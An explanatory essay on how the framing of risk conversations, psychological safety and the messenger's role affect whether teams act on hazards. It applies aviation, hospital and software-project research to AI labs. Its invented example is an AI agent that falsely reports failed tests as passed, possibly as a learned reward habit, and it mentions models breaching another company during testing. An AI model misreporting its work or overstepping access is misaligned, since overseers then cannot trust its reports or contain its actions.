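# How the framing of risk conversations affects whether engineering teams act on hazards

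## How a concern about a hazard becomes a decision, or fails to

People who build and run dangerous technology often notice a problem before it hurts anyone. Their team's response depends on the problem itself, but also on who raises it, how they word it, and what the person in charge wants to see before changing the plan. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied conversations about such problems for decades, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable AI systems, now have similar conversations about harms that could be far larger and that nobody has yet seen.

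A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Ice on a wing is a hazard even while the aircraft is at the gate. Risk also includes how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, so two engineers can agree about a hazard and disagree about the risk. Framing is how someone presents a risk to other people, including the wording, the reference point, which side has to prove its case and what kind of answer the speaker invites. "Is there any reason not to ship?" and "What would convince us that this is safe to ship?" can refer to the same evidence, but a team can treat silence as approval only in response to the first question.

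The best-known framing experiment is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). It asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same options described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme. Every option saves 200 people on average, so the expected number of survivors gives no reason to switch. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point,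 and tend to avoid gambles over gains and accept them over losses. On this account, students who read about lives saved compared the outcomes with 600 deaths and saw gains, while those who read about deaths compared them with no deaths and saw losses.

The effect is real, but smaller than those figures suggest. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave variants of the problem to 1,697 American adults. With the usual wording, people took the gamble in 23.8 per cent of choices about gains and 47.5 per cent of choices about losses. Part of that gap arises because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. When DeKay spelled out both halves of every option, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 per cent. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*,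 found a shift of only 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale among 1,337 Norwegian professionals who answered questions about pensions, layoffs or salaries. Each person answered both versions, though, which may have reduced the difference. These experiments also test a narrow kind of framing, in which the odds are known and participants can't ask questions.

### An invented example: 3 false reports in 400 runs

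In this invented case, a lab is nine days from releasing an AI agent that writes and tests software on its own. The lab's evaluators, who check models for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, review 400 runs. In 3 of them, tests failed but the agent reported that they had passed. Nobody yet knows why. The cause could be a fault in the test software, or a habit the agent learned in training because reports of success earned higher scores.

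Three in 400 is 0.75 per cent. If the 400 runs are a fair sample of future use, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.15 and 2.2 per cent. The count also doesn't show how many of the 400 runs contained a failed test. If only 30 did, the agent misreported one in ten of those runs. An engineer could tell the release manager that 99.25 per cent of runs contained no false report, or that 10,000 runs a day would produce about 75 false reports a day, and both statements would be consistent with the data.

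Three wrong test reports are only a nuisance by themselves. The catastrophic concern is that the agent generally tends to report success whatever the result. The lab would then be unable to rely on its reports about anything, including safety work the lab may later hand to such agents.

### Five steps from noticing to follow-through

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) describes a chain in which a hazard makes someone concerned, that person speaks up, others respond, and the crew averts the threat. In an engineering organisation, the last step involves both deciding on a fix and carrying it out, because a meeting can agree on a fix that nobody then implements. This gives five steps: a concern has to be noticed, voiced, heard, decided on and followed through.

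Noticing a hazard involves both seeing it and being concerned about it. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) staged a scene in which a research assistant prepared to walk across a plank with a stated limit of 30 kg, though it could really carry far more. Of the 75 participants in the final version, 82 per cent thought the plank could break, but only 68 per cent said they were concerned. In the invented example, an evaluator could likewise log three odd runs without thinking they might matter.

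Voicing a concern means telling it to someone who could act on it. Participants in the plank experiment did this by exclaiming, reciting the weight limit, or just asking the assistant, "wait, how heavy are you?" A line in a shared results table hardly counts if nobody with power over the release date reads it.

A concern may go unheard even after someone voices it. Before Kalitta flight 808 stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain, intent on finding a strobe light on the ground, asked where the strobe was. A listener can also hear a suggestion and reject it. In 2009 an air traffic controller offered US Airways 1549 a runway after birds had struck the aircraft. The captain answered that they could not make it, and landed on the Hudson River with no deaths. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie,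 2025) counts that refusal as good listening because the captain dealt with the content of the suggestion.

Next, someone with authority has to choose whether to delay or restrict the release, investigate, or accept the risk and take responsibility for doing so. Timing matters as much as the choice. On Aeroflot 9981, the co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing, but the captain first questioned the request and agreed too late.

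A failure to follow through is the easiest to mistake for success during the meeting, because people have agreed to act. In 1962 a controller told a South African crew on a collision course to descend at once. The crew repeated the instruction back, did not descend, and hit the other aircraft. In an office, the same failure takes longer. For example, a release team promises to investigate three false reports after launch, but by then the evaluators have moved to the next model.

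Losses compound over the steps from concern to decision. If four in five concerns made it through each of five steps, about a third would reach the end (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and perfecting one step would raise that only to 41 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but cockpit evidence also suggests that raising a concern is not enough. Noort and colleagues read the transcripts of 172 air accidents and found that crew members had raised a hazard in all but two. Not every accident resulted from a failure of conversation, however. On SAS 751, the crew recognised and discussed the engine trouble, but the engines had already taken in ice and no decision in the cockpit could repair them.

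### Silence, defensiveness and fatalism

Silence means having a concern and not voicing it. Observers can't easily distinguish it from having no concern, so it is hard to count. The plank experiments therefore asked participants afterwards whether they had been worried. Among those who had, 57 per cent said nothing in one version and 49 per cent in another. The cockpit study used a different measure, which could explain why its result seems to clash with these figures. It counted a flight as "spoke up" if anyone in the crew mentioned any hazard even once, so many individual crew members could still have kept concerns to themselves. The pilots' own lives were also at stake, which is another possible reason for the difference. Researchers often attribute silence to a lack of psychological safety, the shared belief that members of a team can admit errors or take similar risks without being punished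 or humiliated.

A defensive reply protects the plan, or the listener, from being tested. The release manager in the invented example might say that the test software has always been unreliable, and close the ticket. That may be true, but the reply is defensive because it shields the plan and nobody checks. Motives are easy to misread, since the Kalitta captain seems to have been absorbed in another task rather than guarding anything. In *Safety listening in organizations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found 36 different terms and definitions for responses to warnings, most of them framed around the listener's motives. They attribute this to researchers' reliance on surveys and interviews, and prefer to define safety listening by what people do after someone speaks up.

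People who fully accept a warning can still see no point in acting, because they believe the harm will or will not come whatever they do. "Every lab's agents do this, and if we wait, someone else ships first" is a fatalistic answer to the 3 in 400. An evaluator can think this before raising a concern, and a manager can think it after hearing one, so fatalism can stop a concern at almost any step.

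Releasing on time does not by itself show that a concern failed to become a decision. If an engineer reruns the three cases, traces them to a fault in the test software and repairs it, the concern has gone through every step to a decision, even though the lab ships on the planned day.

### What is different about catastrophic concerns in an AI lab

Airlines know a great deal about fatal accidents. Noort and colleagues cite a database that lists 66,682 deaths on commercial and corporate flights between 1962 and 2018. Such a record gives investigators a base rate, meaning how often a given kind of event has occurred in comparable cases. There is no base rate for an AI catastrophe, and no record of how often an agent with a false-report rate of 0.75 per cent went on to do serious damage. The likelihood of a catastrophe, which is one half of the risk, therefore has to be estimated through judgement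 and argument.

The evidence that labs do have is often ambiguous. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of an international expert review, reports that in 2025 major developers released models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out that the systems could help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result establishes neither danger nor safety, so a team's response depends on what it assumes when the evidence is inconclusive.

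Testers also have little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks with new models as American labs raced to bring them to market. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes the developers' own documents. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. The nine-day interval in the invented example is therefore realistic, and a clean result from such a short test would offer little reassurance.

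Noort and colleagues argue that people feel danger most strongly, and have most reason to speak up, when it is fatal, involuntary and personally relevant. A pilot who ignores a warning usually risks their own life, whereas the staff of an AI lab mostly weigh harm to strangers. Strangers can be harmed even before a release: in July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, during safety testing. Outsiders may also have little legal power over the decision to release a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety policy may not break any existing law, so the decision may depend largely on what employees say and whether anyone listens to them.

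### What kinds of evidence exist, and how far to trust them

In scenario experiments, researchers describe a situation and ask people what they would choose or do. The disease problem is one example. In another, reproduced in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, nurses imagine that a friend on the night shift has given a drug to the wrong patient, and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask the friend to report it. Because researchers can assign different versions at random, these experiments are good for showing that a change of wording changes people's answers, though they don't reliably show how many nurses would really speak to the friend.

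Asking people what they did in the past is not much more reliable. In the two plank experiments that tested this, 23 and 19 per cent of participants misreported whether they had spoken up a few minutes earlier, more often by claiming they had when they had not. In interviews, hindsight can also distort people's accounts. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of cancer-ward staff, warns that clinicians who call a colleague's lapse harmless may be excusing their own silence after the fact. Staged situations avoid the memory problem because researchers record behaviour directly, but most of the plank participants were students facing a stranger, with no career at stake.

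Field studies, which observe real teams at work, would provide better evidence, but they are scarce. *Investigating voice in action teams*, a review covering flight crews, medical teams and military units, found 26 studies: 13 surveys, 12 simulations and one field study. Of the 46 empirical studies of listening that Pandolfo and colleagues reviewed, only 2 observed natural behaviour.

Recordings are the best evidence of what people said under pressure, but they don't capture concerns that pilots kept to themselves. Noort and colleagues also had transcripts only from accidents, so their sample leaves out flights on which a warning prevented an accident. In these transcripts, listening improved but speaking up became rarer after airlines began to train crews in teamwork in the early 1980s. This may be because crews who listened the first time did not need to be told again, or because the training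 prevented accidents among the crews who spoke up most, which would remove them from the sample. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) studied 412 incidents and found that good listening helped crews recover their grasp of the situation, which made outcomes less severe. This is stronger support for the value of listening, although crews may also have more time to listen in milder emergencies.

Official inquiries are the main source on decisions and follow-through because, unlike cockpit tapes, they can trace a concern for months through memos, budgets and changes of staff. But they start from a known disaster and rely on witnesses who have reason to remember having warned, so their dated documents deserve more trust than recollections of motives. The people in all these studies were mostly pilots, clinicians, students and office staff, so applying the results to an AI lab is an inference.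 That inference is safer for what happens in a tense meeting than for what happens to a promise in the weeks after it is made.

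## Why people keep concerns to themselves

Suppose two evaluators in the invented example have noticed the three false test reports, and neither mentions them. One thinks speaking up is dangerous, because she remembers the release manager humiliating a colleague who put an earlier release date at risk. The other finds the manager pleasant but thinks speaking up is useless, because he has never known a concern to change a release date. Their silence looks the same from outside, but a change that gets one of them to talk may have no effect on the other.

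### Fear and futility

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, tested whether these two beliefs have different effects. Their meta-analysis pooled results from 162 papers about employees who speak up and employees who hold back. Perceived impact, the belief that speaking up is likely to change something, accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in speaking up that their model predicted, and psychological safety for 28 per cent. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85 per cent and perceived impact for 11 per cent. These are shares of the predicted variation only, so we can use them to compare the two beliefs but not to tell how much of people's behaviour the beliefs explain together. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed a panel of employees for six months.

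Speaking up and silence can have different causes because people have many concerns and may raise some while withholding others. An evaluator can file a dozen bug reports a week and not mention the one that would delay the release. Across the pooled studies, the correlation between speaking up and silence was only −0.15, where −1 would make them perfect opposites, so a lab that counts the concerns its staff raise learns little about what they hold back. *When is silence golden?*, a meta-analysis covering 63,134 employees, likewise found that psychological safety explained a large share of silence, while factors such as autonomy explained more of speaking up. Burnout also overlaps more with silence than with speaking up, according to *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025), though exhausted people may simply stop talking.

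The remedy for fear is protection, such as an anonymous form or a manager who visibly doesn't punish bad news. The frightened evaluator might use the form, but the other evaluator has no reason to, because having a form is no sign that anyone will move the date. That person needs to see what happened to the last few concerns, including who decided to ship anyway and why. Publishing that record would do little to help the frightened evaluator if the manager still ridicules people in meetings.

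Futility in this sense is narrower than fatalism. The second evaluator may be sure that a two-week delay would solve the problem but doubt that anyone would grant it.

### Edmondson's hospital wards and office-furniture teams

Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher most closely associated with psychological safety, came to the subject through an unexpected result. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she predicted that hospital units with better leadership would have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting wards and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit. Staff separately rated their nurse managers, and units that rated them higher for coaching had more detected errors, with a correlation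 of 0.74.

Edmondson argued that well-led units were more willing to reveal their mistakes, though they may have made more of them too. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them. The correlation was 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that chart reviewers also found, which depend less on candour. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error counts except for one unit. With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Any organisation that counts reports has the same difficulty, and an AI lab that compared two evaluation teams by the number of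 anomalies they log could reward the team that hides more.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, then measured psychological safety directly at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. In 51 teams, 427 people rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also rated their team's learning behaviour, which includes seeking feedback and talking about errors. Managers who received each team's work rated its learning behaviour too. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the differences between teams in learning behaviour when members did the rating, and 35 per cent when outsiders did. The lower figure is more trustworthy because people who like their team may rate it highly on every question. Outsiders also gave better performance ratings to teams with more learning behaviour.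 Once Edmondson took that behaviour into account, psychological safety made no significant further difference to performance.

Interviews gave a better idea of what a safe team does. Members of one team that stained furniture parts used to respond to criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic. By the time Edmondson studied them, they thanked anyone who pointed out drips on a finished part. They also showed parts to outsiders without saying what worried them, so the team's concerns didn't influence the outsiders' opinions.

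The study covered one company at one point in time, so it can't show that psychological safety caused the learning. It is also a poor test of whether people stay quiet because they think speaking up is futile. Edmondson reasoned that people admit errors when they expect no rejection and believe the team can use the information. She measured the second belief by having people rate statements about their team's ability to achieve its goals. Adding this belief to safety did not significantly improve the prediction of learning when members rated their own learning, but it did when outsiders rated it. However, someone can think their team is very capable and still expect the manager above it to ignore a warning, which may be why Sherf and colleagues found a much larger role for perceived impact.

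Later research confirms a moderate link with speaking up. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After correction for measurement error, safety correlated with learning behaviour at 0.62 among individuals and 0.52 among groups. Its correlation with speaking up was 0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation. These figures mostly relate people's reports of how they feel to their own or their colleagues' reports of what they do. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, found that all 217 studies they reviewed used self-report and none observed behaviour. Self-reports can be wrong, but the plank experiments showed specifically that some people misreport whether they spoke up.

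### Blame on software projects

On an engineering project, bad news usually implies that somebody did poor work, which makes people reluctant to report it. Mark Keil and other information-systems researchers have studied this reluctance through role-playing experiments about troubled software projects. *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2004) examined organisational climate and information asymmetry, which exists when the person doing the work knows things about it that the manager doesn't. A worker with that advantage can hide trouble for months. The study added both factors to a model from research on whistle-blowing, and the combined model explained a significant portion of the differences in people's reluctance to report. The invented example has the same asymmetry, because the release manager knows only what the evaluators choose to pass on about the 400 runs.

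Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, ran an experiment in the United States and South Korea on saving face, or protecting one's standing with others. They varied whether participants could shift the blame. This significantly affected the Americans' willingness to report the bad news, which suggests that they were weighing who would be blamed as well as how badly the project was going. The effect on the Koreans was not statistically significant, but it may have been too small for the experiment to detect. When participants could not shift the blame, the two groups did not differ significantly. The participants were playing a role and had no job or reputation to lose.

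In the invented example, the false reports could come from a fault in the test software, which would embarrass the people who maintain it, or from a habit learned in training, which would embarrass the people who trained the agent. An evaluator could make the news easier to deliver by reporting the three cases before anyone has a theory about the cause.

### Unspoken rules about speaking to the boss

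Many employees would hesitate to raise a problem without solid data or a solution, because they believe that nobody should. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined such beliefs in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. An implicit voice theory is a rule that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Besides the rule about data, Detert and Edmondson identified four others. People assumed that a boss identifies with the existing way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally. They also thought it wrong to go over the boss's head or to embarrass the boss in front of others, and they expected speaking up to harm their careers. These beliefs added significantly to the explanation of why employees stay silent.

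People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. As Detert and Edmondson put it, "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An engineer who doesn't question a senior colleague's design in a full meeting may see this as good manners. People who defer to others may also stay quiet without feeling afraid. An article in Ivey Business Journal describes a new intelligence analyst who sees signs of a military build-up that his team's draft report rules out. He says nothing because he assumes his teammates know more than he does.

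*A Multi-Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* points out that the usual remedies for silence assume people deliberately weigh whether speaking up would work and how risky it would be. Someone who follows a rule out of habit may never weigh either, so a general promise not to punish anyone might not affect them. A manager would probably do better to contradict the particular rule, for instance by asking people to report anything odd they have seen, even a single case they can't explain. In an AI lab, the rule about data may be the most harmful of the five. The first sign of a serious problem could appear in only three of 400 runs, and the model may already be in use by the time someone has solid data. Formal reporting channels often require going over the boss's head, so the rule against doing that discourages people from using them, at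 AI labs as elsewhere.

### High safety, high standards and routine work

Even if both evaluators speak up, the manager can ignore or overrule them, which researchers call the deaf effect. Psychological safety predicts that people will speak up, but whether it predicts better results is much less clear. In the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, psychological safety correlated with individuals' task performance at 0.40 when someone rated the performance, but at only 0.07 when it was measured objectively. The correlation was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, so the published results may be too favourable. Among groups, however, the type of measure made no significant difference.

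*The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) presents a stronger challenge. Across its five studies, moderate psychological safety was associated with better performance of prescribed job duties, but performance declined at high levels. Collective accountability, in which members answer jointly for their work, could reduce the decline. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that nobody wants a nurse to experiment with how to administer medicine. According to a critique on the Psych Safety website, which promotes the concept, the paper wrongly treats complex work such as nursing as routine, and the declines are very small, rest on sparse data and conflict with some of the paper's own statistical models. If the critique is right about the data, the case for an upper limit on psychological safety is weak. Even if the decline is real, it concerns prescribed duties and does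 not show that teams with very high psychological safety report fewer hazards.

Edmondson had addressed much of this before the paper appeared. In 1999 she wrote that psychological safety does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness", and that time spent on learning could reduce efficiency in highly routine, repetitive work. In a 2020 interview with Lean Blog, she presented safety and accountability as compatible, because a team can expect careful work and still make it safe to admit an error. An evaluation team needs both, because it should run the same test the same way every time, and its members should feel free to say that the test looks wrong.

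Evidence from schools supports the claim about accountability better than the claim about safety. Higgins and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, followed 545 New York City public schools over three years. Schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to meet their federal performance target, while psychological safety on its own was associated with worse results. Schools with high accountability and relatively low safety did best, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that without accountability, people speak freely about matters that don't affect the work. However, safety was never low in absolute terms in these schools, so the study doesn't support frightening people. Meeting a school performance target is also very different from reporting a hazard.

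### How a leader opens the discussion

How a leader describes the work affects how raising a concern comes across. If the release manager opens the meeting by calling the release routine and asking for sign-off, an evaluator who brings up three odd runs is contradicting the manager and holding up everyone else. If the manager instead says that the lab has never released an agent like this one and that each person has probably seen something the others missed, the same evaluator is giving the manager information they invited. This opening should make the most difference to junior staff and people from other teams, who have the least standing to interrupt a routine meeting. It also relaxes the rule that concerns need solid data, because people expect to see things they can't yet explain when the work is uncertain.

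In Edmondson's hospital interviews, one nurse explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another unit of the same hospital said that people who made mistakes were put on trial. Both units handled dangerous drugs, but the danger counted as a reason to speak only in the first. Harvard Magazine reports that managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff, while those in punitive units tended to wear business suits.

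Surveys support the idea that leaders affect psychological safety. Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between psychological safety and inclusive leadership, in which leaders invite and welcome contributions. But inclusive leadership describes how leaders usually behave, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of a few sentences at the start of a meeting. Edmondson's 1999 study can't isolate it either, because its three questions about coaching were about whether leaders were available, not what they said.

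The article in Ivey Business Journal describes a more deliberate attempt at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The chief of staff told a new team of analysts to show the agency's leaders how analysis should be done, and to choose its own goals and methods. Many members were uncomfortable with the loose instructions. Four weeks later, two analysts broke with the agency's custom by questioning a decision made at a meeting they had missed, and their colleagues reopened it. The instructions may have helped, but the team was also attending workshops on how to disagree, and the account comes from the consultant who worked with the team.

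People may also not believe an invitation to raise concerns until they see how the first concern is received. According to the University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations*, Alan Mulally, then chief executive of Ford, repeatedly asked his senior team to share concerns before one of them did. Mulally thanked that person and asked what the others could do to help. Thanking the person made it safer for the next one to speak, and asking how to help suggested that speaking would achieve something. Alfred Sloan, who led General Motors for decades, responded to a unanimous meeting by proposing to postpone the decision until the next one, so that his colleagues had time to develop disagreement. In the invented example, the release manager would have to give up some of the nine days to do the same.

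## How the wording of a warning and the role of the messenger change the response

Suppose one of the evaluators tells the release manager that the agent misreported its tests in 3 of 400 runs. The manager can still ship on the planned day without looking into it. Researchers call this the deaf effect and first studied it on software projects, where an auditor may have to tell a manager, close to a deadline, that a system is not ready.

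### Auditors whom managers ignored

Keil and Robey coined the term after interviewing 42 auditors about troubled software projects. Some of the auditors' warnings led managers to bring a project under control or cancel it, but others had no effect. One auditor suspected that executives did not believe a warning because the project manager and the head of information systems contradicted it. Another kept taking concerns to higher levels until the company thanked the auditor over lunch and ended the job. An auditor whose warning succeeded thought it had helped to approach the project team as a colleague with the same goals rather than as a policeman.

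Keil and Robey heard only the auditors' side of these disputes, and the friendly approach may have worked because that manager was already willing to listen. To separate the effect of the approach from the manager's willingness to listen, later researchers gave people the same written description of a troubled project and varied who delivered the warning.

### Credibility, and whether warning is the messenger's job

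*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes two of these experiments. In the first, published in 2006, Cuellar and two colleagues varied the credibility of an auditor who reported bad news. Participants found the report more relevant when the auditor was more credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to abandon the failing plan.

In the second experiment, 105 undergraduates played project leaders who had just heard that their project was in serious trouble and had to choose between launching the system, as their management wanted, and holding it for further testing. Cuellar again varied the reporter's credibility, and also varied whether reporting problems was part of that person's job, which he calls role prescription. Both affected how relevant the students found the report. That relevance, the students' perception of the risk and their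 general willingness to take risks all affected the decision. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, likewise found that people ignored messengers who lacked credibility or had no duty to report. Men were more likely than women to do so, because they saw less risk and were more willing to take it.

In Keil (1998), *Blowing the Whistle*, professionals who audit and control information systems largely agreed that reporting a runaway project is part of their role, with an average rating of 4.13 out of 5. Evaluators at an AI lab have a similar duty, but an engineer who comes across the three false reports while repairing a server does not. The experiments suggest that the release manager would take the engineer's report less seriously than an evaluator's, even if it contained the same evidence. The engineer could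 ask an evaluator to confirm the three cases and present them jointly, or the lab could make reporting part of everyone's job, though the experiments did not test either remedy.

Cuellar's *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) found that people were more likely to ignore or overrule bad news when they thought failure was unlikely, overestimated their control over the project, or saw the organisation as highly politicised. In a politicised lab, a manager may wonder which team gains from a delay before asking whether the agent misreports its tests.

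### Partners and opponents

An auditor can be credible and still seem to be out to embarrass the manager. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, ran two experiments comparing responses to messengers seen as partners and as opponents. When participants saw the messenger as a partner, they found the warning more relevant, perceived a higher risk and were less willing to continue the project. The pattern was similar among students and practitioners. The partner's advantage was larger when participants felt that they had a lot of control over the project. Cuellar's result about control seems to conflict with this because he was describing an illusion of control. A manager who really can change a project can use a partner's warning, but one who only imagines being in control may think it unnecessary.

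Later experiments reused the scenario, which resembles the decision at the AI lab. The participant plays a senior vice-president at an insurance company that is about to launch a system for viewing pensions. Being first to market would earn 60 million euros, but a late launch or an unreliable first month would earn nothing. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, reports serious weaknesses in how the team tested the system's data exchange with other systems and advises against continuing as planned.

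One version of the scenario describes Mr Johnson as a trusted partner who helps project owners succeed. The other says he has a long history of exposing failures and is "an OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED". Anyone who believes that description has good reason to discount his warning. The experiments therefore show that distrust matters, but real managers form their own impressions of an auditor over months, so their responses would probably differ less.

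*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested whether backing from the executive board helps an auditor whom managers dislike. The participants were 93 accounting students in Belgium with an average of about three months' work experience. Among the 78 whose answers were usable, strong board support made no overall difference to their willingness to continue. Whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent mattered much more. Adding that factor to the analysis raised the share of variation explained in the decision from 12 to 28 per cent.

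The board's support seemed to help an opponent, but it may have made a partner less persuasive. The researchers suggest that strong backing might have drawn attention to the penalties for ignoring the auditor, which could have made participants think about losses and take more risk. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the harm to partners could easily be due to chance. It would still be sensible for an evaluator who gets on well with the release manager to raise the false reports with the manager before asking the chief executive to intervene.

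A messenger can be a partner without being close to the leader. In *Who says there's a problem?*, MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2019) studied 55 leaders and 214 of their employees, using specific messages about a typical work situation. Leaders were more interested in warnings from high-ranking employees they were not close to. Contrary to what the researchers expected, employees who had a good relationship with their leader were less likely to send warnings. A friend may not want to spoil a good relationship, so a lab that relies on friendly evaluators could receive fewer warnings, even if managers take each one more seriously.

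### Why a warning about losses can make a manager gamble

People often try to make a warning more forceful by describing what the organisation stands to lose. Nuijten and colleagues tested this by describing the results of continuing or redirecting the project as either gains or losses. The partner's advantage was smaller when the results were described as losses.

The likely reason is the reversal in the disease problem, where people avoided a gamble described in terms of lives saved and accepted the same gamble described in terms of deaths. Suppose that investigating the false reports is certain to delay the release by 14 days. Releasing on time has an 80 per cent chance of causing no delay and a 20 per cent chance of forcing a recall that takes 70 days. The average loss is 14 days either way, since 20 per cent of 70 is 14. A manager who measures losses from the planned date sees a choice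 between a certain loss and a good chance of losing nothing, and may gamble to avoid the certain loss.

The same choice looks different to a manager who starts from the 70 days a recall would lose. Investigating then saves 56 of those days for certain, while releasing on time has an 80 per cent chance of saving all 70 and a 20 per cent chance of saving none. Both options again save 56 days on average, but investigating is now the safe way to keep a gain. The figures are invented and leave out harm to users, which would count against releasing on time. They illustrate how an evaluator who says "we will lose two weeks, or we could lose ten" may encourage the manager to take the chance by describing both options as losses.

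Nuijten and colleagues found that framing a warning in terms of losses weakened the effect of having a partner as the messenger. They did not find that warnings about losses fail, so their result doesn't mean that every warning should be about gains. *Framing prisoners and chickens* (2010) points out that studies of whether people cooperate more when they face losses have had inconsistent results. A release decision can involve a similar dilemma, because its outcome depends partly on what competitors do. In DeKay's experiment, the framing effect shrank when he spelled out both halves of every option. An evaluator can do the same by stating what would be lost by delaying and what the delay could prevent.

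### Telling managers what their peers do

Hotel guests reuse more towels when they read on a card that most other guests do. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* describes an experiment that applied this idea to the pension project. In one version, Mr Johnson tells the participant that most project owners in the company redirect a project in these circumstances, and advises the participant to join them. In the other, he only advises redirecting it.

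The researchers recruited 171 students at two Belgian universities. The sentence about peers made the students less willing to continue when Mr Johnson was a partner, but had no significant effect when he was an opponent. The evidence for this result is weak. The researchers dropped 44 of the 147 students with usable answers because they could not correctly say afterwards whether the warning had mentioned peers. Dropping them may have undone the random assignment, because students who remember such a sentence may differ from those who don't. The researchers also tested only for an effect in the direction they predicted, which gave a p-value of 0.036. A test for an effect in either direction would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

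A later experiment with 88 American managers supports the idea, though less directly. Managers who read the sentence were more likely to think their peers would stop, and those who thought so were less willing to continue.

Information about peers can also encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. At Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, a sign meant to discourage theft told visitors that many people before them had taken petrified wood, and theft rose. Telling a release manager that "every lab's agents do this" could have the same effect, even if the evaluator means to show how widespread the problem is. An evaluator should also mention only what peers have actually done, and if the lab has never faced a case like the current one, there is no record to cite.

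All of these experiments share a weakness because participants judged written scenarios and most were students. They had not spent months on the project, and nobody would hold them to their decision later. They also rated their willingness to continue, whereas a real manager can agree with a warning and still not act on it. The results from practitioners and managers make it less likely that the effects are limited to students, but those participants also read scenarios. The direction of the larger effects, such as the difference between a partner and an opponent, is safer to rely on than their size.

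### Supporting and challenging the plan

Evidence from real workplaces shows that messengers can suffer for giving a warning. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises three studies by the management researcher Ethan Burris (2012), who distinguishes supportive voice, which defends existing policies or practices, from challenging voice, which tries to change them. Most speaking up about safety is challenging, because it asks someone to change a plan.

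In Burris's first study, of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, managers who challenged existing practice more received lower performance ratings, and those who supported it received higher ones. Poor performers may simply complain more, so he then had 45 business students and working professionals act as managers and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported the existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to adopt the challenger's ideas. In a third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department at a small chain of bookshops. Team leaders again gave lower ratings to members who challenged them, and endorsed fewer of those members' suggestions.

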